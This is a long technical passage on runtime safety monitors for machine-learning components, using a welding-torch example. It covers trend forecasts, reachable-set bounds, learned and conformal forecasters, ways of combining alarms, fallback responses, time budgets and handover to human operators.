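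Kaakai and Raffi base near-future monitoring on this kind of trend analysis. The calculation is easy, but the slope is only an estimate. If the offset is really rising by 0.3 mm a second, the limit is 1.0 s away and the stop must begin now.

### Why the monitor needs a pessimistic forecast

Suppose the monitor fits a straight line to the last $n$ readings, each with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard error of the line's position $h$ cycles ahead is

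$$s(h)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{12\left(h+\frac{n-1}{2}\right)^2}{n(n^2-1)}}.$$

With ten readings and noise of 0.05 mm, $s$ is 0.081 mm for a forecast 1.0 s ahead. The average forecast is 0.9 mm, which is within the limit. The offset should stay below the 95% quantile with 95% probability, but this quantile is $0.9 + 1.645 \times 0.081 = 1.03$ mm, which exceeds the limit. A monitor that uses the quantile would therefore stop the torch, while one that uses the average would wait.

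If a monitor waits until the average forecast reaches the limit, the risk of stopping too late can be as high as about 50%. The right quantile to use instead depends on the costs of late and unnecessary stops. If a late stop costs 99 times as much as an unnecessary one, it is worth stopping once the probability of a violation exceeds 1%, which is when the 99% quantile of the forecast crosses the limit.

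The formula assumes that the trend continues in a straight line. It therefore overstates the danger if the torch's controller is already correcting the offset, and understates it if a fault is accelerating. To reduce these errors, more elaborate forecasters use a model of the machine or learn from recorded runs.

### Bounds from a model of the machine

A reachable set contains every state the machine could reach from its present state within a given time. If the model is right and the whole set lies inside the safe region, no violation can occur in that time. Sha's test of whether $f(x,u)$ lies in $R$ is a one-step version of this check with an exact model.

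Suppose engineers can show that the torch's offset never changes faster than 0.3 mm a second and that each measurement is within 0.05 mm of the true value. If the measured offset is 0.7 mm, the true offset 1.0 s later could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.05 mm, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the measured offset is 0.6 mm, the true offset could reach at most 0.95 mm in that time, so the monitor can safely wait.

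The calculation is harder when a neural network controls the machine, because the monitor must also bound the network's output over a whole range of inputs. Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, notes that most methods for computing such reachable sets work offline and are too slow for a running machine. Lan's alternative is an interval observer, which tracks a lower and an upper bound on the state. The machine follows

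$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+f(y_t,u_t)+w_t, \qquad y_t=Cx_t+v_t,$$

where $x$ is the state, $y$ the measurement, $u$ the input and $f$ the network. Engineers supply limits for the starting state, the input, the disturbance $w$ and the measurement noise $v$. At each cycle, the observer:

1. works out the range of measurements that the current bounds allow;
2. bounds the network's output layer by layer, using the upper inputs with positive weights and the lower inputs with negative weights to get the upper bound, and the reverse for the lower bound;
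3. moves both bounds forward one cycle, assuming the worst disturbance and noise, and corrects them with the actual measurement.

A matrix $L$ sets the strength of the correction. The gap $\delta x$ between the bounds then follows

$$\delta x_{t+1}=(A-LC)\,\delta x_t+\delta f+|L|\,\delta v+\delta w,$$

where the last three terms come from the uncertainty in the network's output, the noise and the disturbance. Lan chooses $L$ in advance so that the true state stays between the bounds and old uncertainty dies away. With a single state, if $A-LC$ is 0.5 and the other terms add 0.02 mm per cycle, the gap settles at 0.04 mm.

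As long as the supplied limits hold, the next state is guaranteed to be inside the predicted interval. If the whole interval is inside the safe region, the next state is therefore safe. If the interval extends outside the region, the next state may be unsafe, or the interval may be too wide.

Lan tested the observer in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, with a small network controlling the following car. The monitor triggered emergency braking whenever the lowest predicted distance to the car ahead fell to 5 m. This prevented a collision that happened without the monitor. But each forecast covered only 0.05 s, so the room to brake came mainly from the 5 m limit. For the torch, a one-cycle forecast would give 0.1 s of warning, a tenth of the time it needs to stop. The monitor could repeat the prediction for more cycles, but the interval would usually widen without new measurements to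 correct it.

If a disturbance exceeds its supplied limit, the state may leave the predicted interval while the monitor still accepts. A measurement outside its predicted range would reveal this, and Lan uses the same check to detect sensor faults. The check caught all three simulated position errors, the smallest of which was 0.05 m. It also caught speed errors of 0.12 and 0.2 m/s but missed one of 0.09 m/s. It caught none of the three acceleration errors because the predicted interval covered the car's whole acceleration range, from −3 to 2 m/s². Wider disturbance limits make the guarantee safer to rely on, but they also widen the predicted intervals and can leave the check unable to detect faults.

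This method suits small control networks with measured inputs. No equation of this form describes how the torch's position produces a camera image. An engineer could treat the vision network's error as a bounded disturbance, but nobody can prove that bound.

### Learned forecasts of a safety metric

A learned forecaster needs recorded runs instead of equations. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, compared four of them on simulated aircraft taxiing and lane keeping. They forecast a safety metric, which measures how close the whole system is to breaking a safety requirement. For an aircraft that must stay within 5 m of the runway's centreline, it is

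$$m_t=|e_t|-5,$$

where $e_t$ is the actual distance from the centreline in metres. A value of zero or more is a violation. This choice avoids alarms about harmless errors by the network. If a car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps a safe distance, nothing dangerous has happened.

The forecaster receives the metric's recent values, the network's recent outputs and fixed facts about the run, such as the time of day and cloud cover. It predicts several quantiles of the metric for each step up to the forecast horizon. The monitor raises an alarm if the chosen quantile reaches zero at any step. It doesn't need access to the network's internal states, so it would also work with a network supplied as a sealed unit.

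Sharifi and colleagues score each quantile $q$ with the loss

$$L_q(m,\hat m)=q\,\max(0,m-\hat m)+(1-q)\,\max(0,\hat m-m),$$

where $\hat m$ is the forecast. At $q=0.995$, a forecast that is too low costs 199 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. A forecaster trained on this loss therefore learns to be pessimistic.

In the taxiing simulation, a small network called TinyTaxiNet estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from camera images. The team ran 1,996 scenarios of about 200 s each, with limits of 5 m on distance and 5° on heading error. In the driving simulation, a network called Dave-2 steered a car around a track in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. The team cut 31 laps into 175 episodes averaging 17.5 s, again with a 5 m limit. The forecast horizon was 3 s in both simulations, about the minimum time a person needs to take over.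 The lookback window, the recent history used for each forecast, was 9 s for taxiing and 3 s for driving.

One of the four forecasters, DeepAR, predicts a single step and feeds the result back in to predict the next. It does not use the network's outputs. Seq2Seq and MQCNN read the lookback window with a convolutional network and predict all the steps at once. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) also predicts all the steps at once, but uses attention, a mechanism that learns which past moments matter most. With the 99.5% quantile, their average scores over 30 training runs were:

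| Forecaster | Centreline distance: recall / precision | Heading: recall / precision | Lane keeping: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1.000 / 0.924 | 0.932 / 0.308 | 0.985 / 0.605 |
| DeepAR | 1.000 / 0.712 | 0.746 / 0.118 | 0.911 / 0.610 |
| MQCNN | 0.979 / 0.956 | 0.738 / 0.249 | 0.985 / 0.460 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.966 / 0.967 | 0.564 / 0.261 | 0.955 / 0.505 |

TFT missed far fewer violations when it used the 99.5% quantile instead of the median, but it raised many more false alarms. For centreline distance, misses fell from 729 to 17 on average, while false alarms rose from 348 to 4,026. For heading, misses fell from 867 to 154, while false alarms rose from 345 to 4,809.

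The near-perfect results for centreline distance are inflated by easy forecasts. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real one, and once it was there, it was easy to forecast that it would still be there 3 s later. The scores do not separate these cases from new violations. The published figures imply about 49,000 violations in the distance test data but only about 2,300 in the heading data. The heading results are probably a better guide to how well new violations can be forecast. The best heading forecaster missed 7% of violations, and 69% of its alarms were false.

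The test data were also the last 20% of each run, and the forecasters had trained on the earlier parts of the same runs. Their scores therefore do not measure how well they would handle a new run. For the torch, the team should hold out whole welds for testing, and preferably whole types of fault.

TFT did best on imminent violations, but the reason is only partly clear from the experiment. Sharifi and colleagues attribute DeepAR's weakness to its predicting one step at a time, so that each error affects the next prediction. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepAR was the most accurate of the four models when they extended the horizon to 12 s, where errors have longer to build up. DeepAR also had no access to the network's outputs, which may have hurt it at 3 s. Seq2Seq and MQCNN had the same inputs as TFT and also predicted all the steps at once, so attention is a plausible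 reason for TFT's advantage over them, but no test isolated its effect.

Forecasting needed little computing time or memory. TFT, MQCNN and Seq2Seq took about 2 ms per forecast, whatever the horizon. DeepAR took 10 ms with a 12 s horizon and a 36 s lookback, and much longer with a 108 s lookback. These times are averages measured on a data-centre processor. A safety monitor has to meet its deadline every time, so engineers should measure the slowest forecasts on the actual hardware, although the torch's 100 ms cycle leaves plenty of room. TFT occupied about 175 MB of memory and peaked at 700 MB during forecasts with the longest windows, which is 17.5% of the memory of a small embedded graphics processor.

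A bigger practical obstacle is that the monitor needs the actual value of the safety metric during operation. Sharifi and colleagues suggest using satellite positioning to get it for the aircraft. The torch would need something like the separate laser, since a forecast based only on the offset the network reports would repeat the network's mistakes. With the laser installed, a present-time check could already detect a wrong offset, and the forecast would add only an earlier warning.

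Learned quantiles come with no guarantee and are useful only if future runs resemble the training runs. Otherwise, the 99.5% quantile may be far too low without any visible sign. Sharifi and colleagues suggest looking in advance for conditions in which the model forecasts poorly. They fitted a simple decision tree to TFT's centreline scores and found that TFT did worst on afternoons with moderate or heavy cloud.

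### Adding a conformal bound to a forecast

Conformal prediction works for forecasts as well as for single outputs. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies it to temporal-logic rules about the future. The rule for the torch might be that the offset stays within 1.0 mm for the next second. The margin $\rho$ is then 1.0 mm minus the largest offset in that second.

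The direct method calibrates on $K$ whole runs instead of single images. At the same point in each run, it compares the forecast margin $\hat\rho_i$ with the actual margin $\rho_i$. The score $R_i=\hat\rho_i-\rho_i$ is positive when the forecast overestimated the margin. As with single outputs, the cut-off $C$ is the score at position $(K+1)(1-\delta)$ in the sorted list of scores, where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of error. In operation, the monitor accepts only if the forecast margin is greater than $C$.

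Suppose $C$ is 0.15 mm and the forecaster expects the offset to peak at 0.9 mm. The forecast margin is 0.1 mm, so the monitor raises an alarm. The guarantee is

$$P(\rho\ge\hat\rho-C)\ge 1-\delta,$$

and it holds for any forecaster, however poor. A bad one simply produces a large $C$ and more alarms.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it limits the share of all runs that the monitor accepts and that then break the rule. If only 1% of runs break the rule and $\delta$ is 5%, the monitor could miss every violation and still meet the guarantee. To guarantee that the monitor catches 99.9% of those violations, $\delta$ would have to be $0.01\times0.001=10^{-5}$. The position of $C$ in the sorted list must not exceed $K$, so the team would need at least 99,999 calibration runs.

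Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 m for the next 2 s. They used 1,520 runs to train the forecaster and 5,680 to calibrate it. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound held in 96 of 100 test runs, about as the theory predicts. They also report that no run the monitor accepted broke the altitude rule, but this would also be true of a monitor that raised an alarm on every flight. They then tested two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulation, with 200 calibration runs for each, and the bound held in 95 of 100 runs for both.

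The indirect method bounds the state at every future step and then takes the worst case. It shows when the violation might happen and which part of the rule is at risk. To cover all $H$ steps together, it divides $\delta$ by $H$, which widens the bounds as the horizon grows. With $\delta=0.05$ and 200 steps, it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs, while the direct method needs 19.

The proof assumes that the runs are independent and that calibration and operation follow the same distribution. It covers only one decision at a fixed time. A monitor that makes a new decision every 0.1 s has many chances to be wrong during a single weld, so the team has to calibrate for the whole sequence of decisions.

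Some robot monitors apply conformal prediction to successful runs only, which limits false alarms, not missed failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* gives such a guarantee for one part of its Sentinel monitor. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets thresholds in a similar way for a two-armed robot, but warns that the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment because readings depend on one another and conditions change through wear and sensor drift. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) extends the forecasting method to changed conditions. Any such extension must assume a limit on how much conditions change, and a new kind of fault may exceed that limit.

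### Choosing the horizon

The shortest useful horizon depends on how long the fallback takes. The torch needs 1.0 s to stop, and the monitor may not check a dangerous trend until its next cycle, up to 0.1 s later. Allowing another 0.1 s for computation gives a horizon of 1.2 s. A longer horizon would leave more time to stop, but it would also magnify small errors in the slope.

The straight-line forecast shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the torch is steady at 0.5 mm, so every alarm is false. With ten readings, noise of 0.05 mm and the 95% quantile, the results are:

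| Horizon | Allowance added to the forecast | Cycles with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.13 mm | 1 in 290,000 |
| 1.2 s | 0.15 mm | 1 in 13,000 |
| 2.0 s | 0.22 mm | 1 in 48 |
| 3.0 s | 0.31 mm | 1 in 6 |

Even though false alarms would again come in groups, a horizon of 1.2 s would already produce more than the torch's limit of one false alarm in 288,000 images. Fitting the line to 20 readings would make these false alarms negligible even at 2.0 s, but the monitor would be slower to detect a new trend. A faster fallback would help more, because it would shorten the horizon without slowing detection.

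Sharifi and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy with learned forecasters. When they extended the horizon from 3 s to 12 s in the centreline test, all four forecasters missed a larger share of violations, and the precision of TFT, MQCNN and Seq2Seq fell. Extending the lookback window generally helped much less than shortening the horizon. For heading, though, a 3 s lookback was too short for any forecaster to do well.

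### Abrupt faults and unfamiliar failures

A monitor can forecast a failure only if earlier readings contain some sign of it. If a cable snags and pulls the torch from 0.1 to 1.3 mm within one cycle, the earlier readings contain no such sign. Sharifi and colleagues kept the weather constant within each simulated run, so their results do not show how a sudden change would affect their forecasters.

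Bounds from a machine model can allow for a snagged cable if engineers include it as a possible disturbance. But if the model assumes the torch could jump 1.2 mm at any moment, the reachable set will always extend past the limit, and the monitor will block all welding. It makes more sense to prevent such faults mechanically or make the stop faster, and to use forecasts for gradual faults.

A learned forecaster trained only on normal operation can also miss gradual faults. In nearly every normal weld, a correction follows an offset of 0.7 mm. The forecaster learns to predict that correction, so when a dirty lens keeps pushing the offset up, it may still predict a return to 0.4 mm. Conformal calibration on more normal welds would not fix this, because those runs contain no examples of the mistake. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that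 better calibration cannot recover a hazard the model cannot represent.

The training data therefore need to include failures. In Sharifi and colleagues' taxiing study, 52% of the scenarios included a centreline violation in the test portion, and they conclude that a large and varied set of violations is crucial. A factory would have to stage or simulate its failures. It also seems sensible to run the straight-line forecast beside the learned one, because it does not predict that the torch will recover. An alarm from either would stop the torch, but there would be more false alarms. The monitor can also compare each forecast with what happens next. If the offset repeatedly exceeds its 99.5% quantile, the forecaster is no longer reliable, though the monitor can detect this only after the forecast has failed.

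### Tests on physical robots in 2026

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the result of an action before a robot carries it out. A visual detector learns from successful and failed runs to score the risk in the current camera image. A second network predicts how the detector's internal representation will change after the robot's next few planned actions, and the detector scores that prediction too. The monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high. This could catch a bad movement that no trend in past readings would reveal.

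In simulations with two robot policies, adding the forecast to the detector raised balanced accuracy from 0.744 to 0.770 for the first policy and from 0.838 to 0.865 for the second. The first alarm in a failed run also came earlier on average, at 33% of the run instead of 45% for the first policy and 40% instead of 47% for the second, with missed failures counted as 100%. The forecast alone gave alarms only slightly earlier than the detector, so most of the gain in timing came from combining them. Liu and colleagues also used the monitor on a real robot in three manipulation tasks and report that it was effective and added little computing time.

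These timings do not establish that the alarms forecast failures, because they show how far into the run the first alarm came but not when the failure began. The training labels also rise steadily from 0 to 1 over each failed run, whatever happens in it, so the detector may learn to recognise images typical of a long run.

Li and colleagues found that a clock using no sensor data matched a published robot monitor, FIPER, on most tasks. In 816 new simulated runs, they changed only the rule for when a run ends, and the clock's balanced accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.965. They also tested FIPER on runs that were still going after a quarter of the time limit, when elapsed time could not distinguish failures from successes. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough data, not far above chance. They conclude that neither useful early warning of failures nor any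 benefit from acting on it has been established.

Recording when each failure began would help settle the matter. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) marks these start times in recorded runs of simulated and real surgical robots, with ten failed runs per type of failure in each real-robot task. However, it counts a failure as detected only if the score is above the threshold at or after the marked start. An alarm raised only before the failure would therefore not count, and the results measure how quickly the monitor recognises a failure that has already begun.

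## Combining the three verdicts and acting on them

Kaakai and Raffi expect three timescales to catch more anomalies than one because each suits different faults. Some invented detection rates for the torch illustrate the idea. The last column gives the chance that at least one check raises an alarm, if the checks miss faults independently:

| Fault | Present time | Near past | Near future | Any alarm |
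|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated spike | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Oscillation within the limits | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Slow climb towards a limit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.86 |

For the slow climb, the near-past check misses 70% of cases and the near-future check misses 20%, so together they miss 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%.

The independence assumption has a fairly small effect on the combined rate. If the near-past check caught only climbs that the near-future check also caught, the rate would be 0.80 instead of 0.86. Most of the benefit comes from having one good check for each fault. But even 0.92 is far below the torch's target of 99.9%, so combining timescales cannot make up for weak checks.

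False alarms add up too. Suppose the present-time check flags 5% of good cycles, a 3-of-5 vote flags 0.12% and the forecast flags 1%. The share of good cycles with at least one false alarm is then

$$1-0.95\times0.9988\times0.99 = 6.1\%.$$

That is about 2,200 cycles an hour, while the torch may make only one unnecessary stop per 8-hour shift.

### Any alarm, agreement or a weighted score

The decision logic does not have to act on every alarm. With the same invented rates, and again assuming independence, four possible rules compare as follows:

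| Rule for stopping | Spike | Oscillation | Slow climb | False alarms per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 6.1% |
| At least two alarms | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.057% |
| All three alarms | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.00006% |
| Near-past or near-future alarm | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.1% |

Requiring alarms from two of the three checks cuts false alarms by a factor of about 100, but the monitor then misses more than three-quarters of the faults of every kind. Checking three timescales is useful because each check responds to different faults, and a rule that requires agreement loses this advantage.

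The last rule suits the torch best because it misses only isolated spikes, which the next offset can correct. At about 400 cycles an hour, it would still raise far too many false alarms, so both checks would need stricter thresholds. The team should divide the limit on unnecessary stops between the checks, for example by allowing each one stop every two shifts.

Requiring two checks to agree makes more sense when they detect the same fault in different ways. The robot monitor FIPER, introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm only if both the robot's recent camera images are unfamiliar and its planned actions are unusually uncertain. Unfamiliar images alone are weak evidence of failure, because the robot can often cope with them. Across five tasks, average balanced accuracy was 0.67 for the image check, 0.74 for the action check and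 0.78 for the two together.

The gain varied by task. When a robot pushed a chair, each check scored 0.80 and the combination scored 0.96, but in two tasks the combination did no better than the action check alone. Waiting for the checks to agree also delayed detection, which came on average 30% of the way through the time limit instead of 18% or 25%. The scores may also partly reflect the length of the runs, as Li and colleagues' comparison with a clock suggests.

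Requiring two checks to agree before raising an alarm limits false alarms even if the checks are not independent. If each check raises a false alarm in at most 5% of successful runs, both do so in at most 5%. Under the any-alarm rule, where either check is enough, the limit is 10%.

Sentinel, another robot monitor, uses the any-alarm rule. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) describes its two parts, a fast check for erratic actions and a vision-language model that uses video to assess whether the robot is making progress. In simulations where robots mostly failed by steadily doing the wrong thing, the fast check caught 44% of failures and the two parts together caught 93%, with a 7% increase in the false-positive rate.

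The same rule made monitoring worse in a box-closing task where failures were mostly erratic. The fast check already caught 99% of these failures, and adding the video check raised false alarms from 6% to 13% of successful runs and lowered overall accuracy from 0.96 to 0.91. An extra check is therefore worth adding only if it catches failures that the others miss. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* leaves better ways of combining the two checks to future work.

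A weighted score is a compromise between these rules. Each alarm adds a weight, and the torch stops when the total passes a threshold. One natural weight is the logarithm of the check's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate. Using the fault that each check detects best, this gives

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.05}=2.9,\qquad \ln\frac{0.9}{0.0012}=6.6,\qquad \ln\frac{0.8}{0.01}=4.4$$

for present time, near past and near future. With a threshold of 4, either a near-past or a near-future alarm stops the torch, which is the last rule in the table. With a threshold of 5, a near-future alarm is no longer enough by itself, and detection of slow climbs falls from 0.86 to 0.30.

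When the three verdicts are yes-or-no, a weighted score is only a less readable way to write a logical rule. It can do more if each check reports how close a reading is to its limit, because two readings near their limits can then trigger an alarm together. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor of this kind, which combines the uncertainty from sensor noise with the network's own uncertainty. Setting the weights requires recorded failures. A team should never average the scores, because low scores from two checks that cannot detect an oscillation would outweigh a high score from the one that can.

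### Matching the response to the verdict

The any-alarm rule is expensive mainly because every alarm stops the torch. A graded response avoids this by reserving the stop for the strongest evidence. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper that Kaakai co-wrote, describes responses that range from simple alerts to switching to a backup or reducing what the system does. The decision logic then needs to know which check raised the alarm. For the torch, the rules might be:

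| Verdict | Response |
|---|---|
| One present-time flag | Discard the new offset, hold the last accepted one and keep welding |
| Oscillation, or a forecast beyond the limit | Lift the torch clear and pause |
| Three present-time flags in five cycles | Stop and call a technician |
| No verdict, because the monitor has crashed or is late | Stop |

If several rows apply, the system takes the most severe response. The last row matters because a crashed monitor raises no alarms, and the decision logic must not treat the absence of alarms as acceptance.

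Holding an offset is safe only for a short time. If the correct offset changes by at most 0.3 mm a second, holding the old value for 0.4 s adds at most 0.12 mm of error, which is within the torch's 0.3 mm tolerance. Holding the offset lets the present-time check flag 1,800 good images an hour without stopping the line, so the team can keep the check's threshold sensitive. But the held offset may be wrong if the check missed the first bad image, so holding it must not restart the count of flags or the time allowed for a stop.

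Some systems can repair the input instead. IRT SystemX's *A driving force for responsible AI to transform the industry of tomorrow* (2025) describes NeuralDE, a tool from Confiance.ai that removes raindrops and snowflakes from images before a network processes them. The industrial-gas company Air Liquide uses it in production to count outdoor stock, where it halved the counting error at night. A misplaced weld is much more serious than a miscount, and a cleaned image may look normal to the monitor even though it has lost detail the network needed, so a repaired image should guide the torch only if the laser confirms the result.

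A less precise answer may also be enough. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a network unable to tell a car from a truck could report "vehicle". A self-driving car can keep its distance without knowing which it is. They also point out that most studies of machine-learning monitors don't examine what the system should do after an alarm.

The decision logic should be small, because no other component checks it. With four yes-or-no inputs and three operating modes, it has 48 combinations, so a team can test them all. Thales' *Maîtriser l’IA de confiance*, the French version of the white paper, specifies that engineers define the corrective measures in advance. This rules out learned decision logic that generates its own response during a fault.

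### The time budget

An alarm prevents harm only if the whole response fits into the time available:

$$t_{\text{confirm}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{fallback}}<t_{\text{harm}}.$$

The torch can cause harm 2.0 s after the first wrong output. A vote over five images spans 0.4 s, the decision takes 0.1 s and the stop takes 1.0 s, for a total of 1.5 s and a margin of 0.5 s. A vote over 15 images would span 1.4 s and bring the total to 2.5 s, so the torch could do damage before it stopped. The vote can use at most nine images, because ten would take the full 2.0 s and leave no margin.

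Each term should be a worst-case value. An average stopping time of 1.0 s is no help if worn brakes sometimes take 1.6 s. Likewise, the time to harm should come from the fastest dangerous fault.

Requiring confirmation also makes a monitor miss more real problems. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor that checks whether a self-driving model's written reasoning matches the path it plans. On 92 cases, 25 of them real mismatches, requiring two flags in a row instead of one raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but cut recall from 0.88 to 0.60. Requiring three cut recall to 0.44 without improving precision further. The test scored only one moment in each case, so the monitor might have caught some of the missed mismatches a step or two later. Whether a late alarm is still useful depends on the time budget.

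A near-future alarm has a different time budget because it is raised before the violation. If the forecast gives 1.5 s of warning, acting on it at the next cycle takes 1.2 s and fits within that time, but waiting for a 3-of-5 vote could take 0.4 s and would use up the full 1.5 s. The forecast therefore has to be reliable enough to act on almost immediately, which is another reason to give it a milder response than a full stop.

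Checks in the same monitor can also run at different speeds. In Sentinel, the vision-language model took 14 s on average to answer, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled in front of a box but too slow for the torch. We can still use a slow check to decide whether to inspect a finished part or whether to let the torch start the next one.

### Returning control to the network

If the same threshold raises and clears the alarm, the machine may switch back and forth several times a second. For example, noise alone will make a forecast near the 1.0 mm limit cross it repeatedly. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold to clear the alarm than to raise it. The torch might pause when the forecast exceeds 1.0 mm and resume only after the forecast has stayed below 0.8 mm for a set time.

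That time depends on how much the check's misses cluster. Suppose the lens is still dirty and the check misses 10% of bad images. If misses are independent, the chance that five given consecutive images all look clean is 1 in 100,000. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the chance is $0.1\times0.9^4$, or 6.6%, and it takes about 50 consecutive clean-looking images, or 5 s, to bring it below 0.1%.

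An accept verdict during the fallback is weak evidence that the network is fit to take over again. After a stop, the torch is standing still, so even 50 clean images would all show the same scene. An oscillation also disappears when the network no longer controls the torch, whether or not anyone has fixed its cause.

Sha's factory upgrades suggest a better test, because Simplex ran a new unit alongside the old one before using its output. For the torch, the return could work as follows:

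1. A technician finds and removes the cause, for example by cleaning the lens.
2. The torch moves along a test seam without welding. The network computes offsets, but the decision logic uses the laser's measurements to steer.
3. If the two agree within tolerance over the whole seam, the network takes over at reduced speed.
4. Full speed returns once the near-past window has filled with new data.

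If the window still holds flags from before the stop at the handover, they can trigger another stop immediately. If it starts empty, the vote cannot raise an alarm until three images have arrived, and an oscillation takes longer to detect. Reduced speed allows more time during this period. If the output also jumps by more than 0.3 mm at the handover, a rule against such jumps would raise an alarm. The decision logic should move gradually from the old offset to the new one instead of exempting the handover from the rule.

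The decision logic should also count how often the network loses control. A network that passes every restart test but causes a third stop within an hour probably has a fault that the tests do not reproduce. The torch should then stay off until somebody has investigated.

### When the machine cannot stop

Stopping is safe for a torch but not for an aircraft engine. Ferreira and colleagues similarly note that emergency braking may be dangerous for a self-driving car on a motorway. They consider the design of safe recovery procedures for such systems important and neglected.

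Simplex would switch to a simpler controller, but that controller must determine the machine's state without the suspect network. An aircraft has other instruments for this, such as satellite positioning and inertial sensors. They may not be accurate enough for landing, but they can support a climb away from the runway and a second attempt.

The time available for this shrinks during the approach. The runway detector that Dario and colleagues monitor has to work from 3 nautical miles to 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 m) from the runway. At an assumed 70 m/s, the aircraft has about 80 s left at the first distance and 2 s at the second. The decision logic therefore needs different fallbacks for different distances. It should also identify the last point from which the aircraft can safely climb away, and require an alarm-free record from the monitor before that point. After it, an alarm may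 come too late to help, so the landing should not depend on the network alone.

If every fallback carries a risk, acting on an alarm is not always the safer choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is genuine, $a$ the chance that an uncorrected error causes an accident, and $b$ the chance that the fallback causes one. Switching reduces the risk only if

$$p\,a>b.$$

Suppose 4% of alarms are genuine and half of uncorrected errors end in an accident, so the chance that ignoring an alarm ends in an accident, $pa$, is 2%. A fallback that fails once in 1,000 uses is clearly better than ignoring the alarm, but one that fails once in 20 uses is worse. A monitor with many false alarms may therefore need a better fallback before it is useful in flight.

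Another option is to look again before choosing. Ferreira and colleagues describe using a higher-resolution sensor on the part of the scene where the network is uncertain. A drone searching for an emergency landing site could do this while hovering, if its battery allows. Such sensors may use too much energy or computing time to run continuously, but they can be worth running for a few seconds after an alarm.

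### Handing over to a person

People cannot serve as the torch's emergency fallback, because the torch can do harm in 2.0 s and Sharifi and colleagues allow at least 3 s for a person to take over. Handing control to a driver has the same weakness when a fast reaction is needed. A technician is much more useful after the stop, when there is time to inspect the part, find the cause and decide whether to restart.

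Weld inspection allows more time, but Renault started its project because an operator's vigilance is likely to drop when almost all the welds are good. A monitor that sends doubtful cases back to this operator depends on the same attention that the project was meant to supplement. If the monitor flags 95% of the network's dangerous errors and the operator corrects 90% of those, together they avert only 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The operator may also catch some of the unflagged errors, but has little reason to look closely without an alarm.

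The operator sees the same photographs as the network, so if an image is too dark to show a crack, the operator may miss it too. Renault already investigates welds classified as "unknown" more deeply, so an alarm could automatically put the weld in this category and trigger a new photograph or a physical inspection. This works only if false alarms are rare enough that operators keep taking alarms seriously.

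A plant can measure how well the operator performs instead of assuming it. It could mix photographs of known bad welds into the normal stream, record how many the operator catches, and use that figure in the coverage calculation. The test cases would also give the operator more defects to find, which may help them stay attentive. Hiding the network's verdict until the operator has judged the weld would make the two verdicts more independent, but each weld would take somewhat longer to check.

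According to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), Renault's quality managers were reluctant to use the AI system at stations where an operator monitored quality, especially for critical welds. One good reason for caution is that the system could make the operator less attentive without being reliable enough to make up for it.

### Tests of the combined monitor

In 2023, Kaakai and Raffi reported no results for near-past monitoring, near-future monitoring or the three timescales combined, but promised them in later papers. As of December 2026, neither IRT SystemX nor Thales appears to have published them.

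Confiance.ai continued to work on related tools. In 2024, IRT SystemX reported that the partners had evaluated robustness, explainability and monitoring functions on Renault's weld inspection, but it gave no detection or false-alarm rates. The programme ended in September 2024, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance AI project deploying AI in the service of critical systems*.

TADkit is the closest tool to a near-past monitor in IRT SystemX's 2025 selection of results. It combines more than ten methods for finding anomalies in time series, and the partners applied it to cases from Air Liquide and the shipbuilder Naval Group. Its technology readiness level was 3 on a scale of 9, which usually means an experimental proof of concept. TADkit could help a team build near-past checks, but it does not forecast violations or combine verdicts into a safe output.

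Thales lists the 2023 paper in the references of its white paper and presents runtime monitoring as increasingly important, but reports no test of the design. The white paper defines an anomaly as anything outside the ODD. This is narrower than the 2023 definition, which also covers a network violating a safety property in ordinary conditions. Under the white paper's newer definition, the torch's oscillation on clean, well-lit steel would not be an anomaly.

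The published experiments cover only parts of the design. Dario and colleagues, some of whom work at Thales, combined three monitors in series, but all three check each image on its own. Liu and colleagues' robot monitor combined a present-time check with a forecast but had no separate near-past check. Results for the full design may still exist in Confiance.ai's online catalogue of methods and components, or inside the partner companies.

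## Measuring how much safety the monitor adds

The same monitor can get very different scores on two test sets. Suppose a check catches 90% of the torch network's wrong offsets (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 5% of the right ones. If a share $b$ of the images are bad, the share of its alarms that are genuine (its precision) is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.9\,b}{0.9\,b+0.05\,(1-b)}.$$

| Share of images that are bad | Precision |
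|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |

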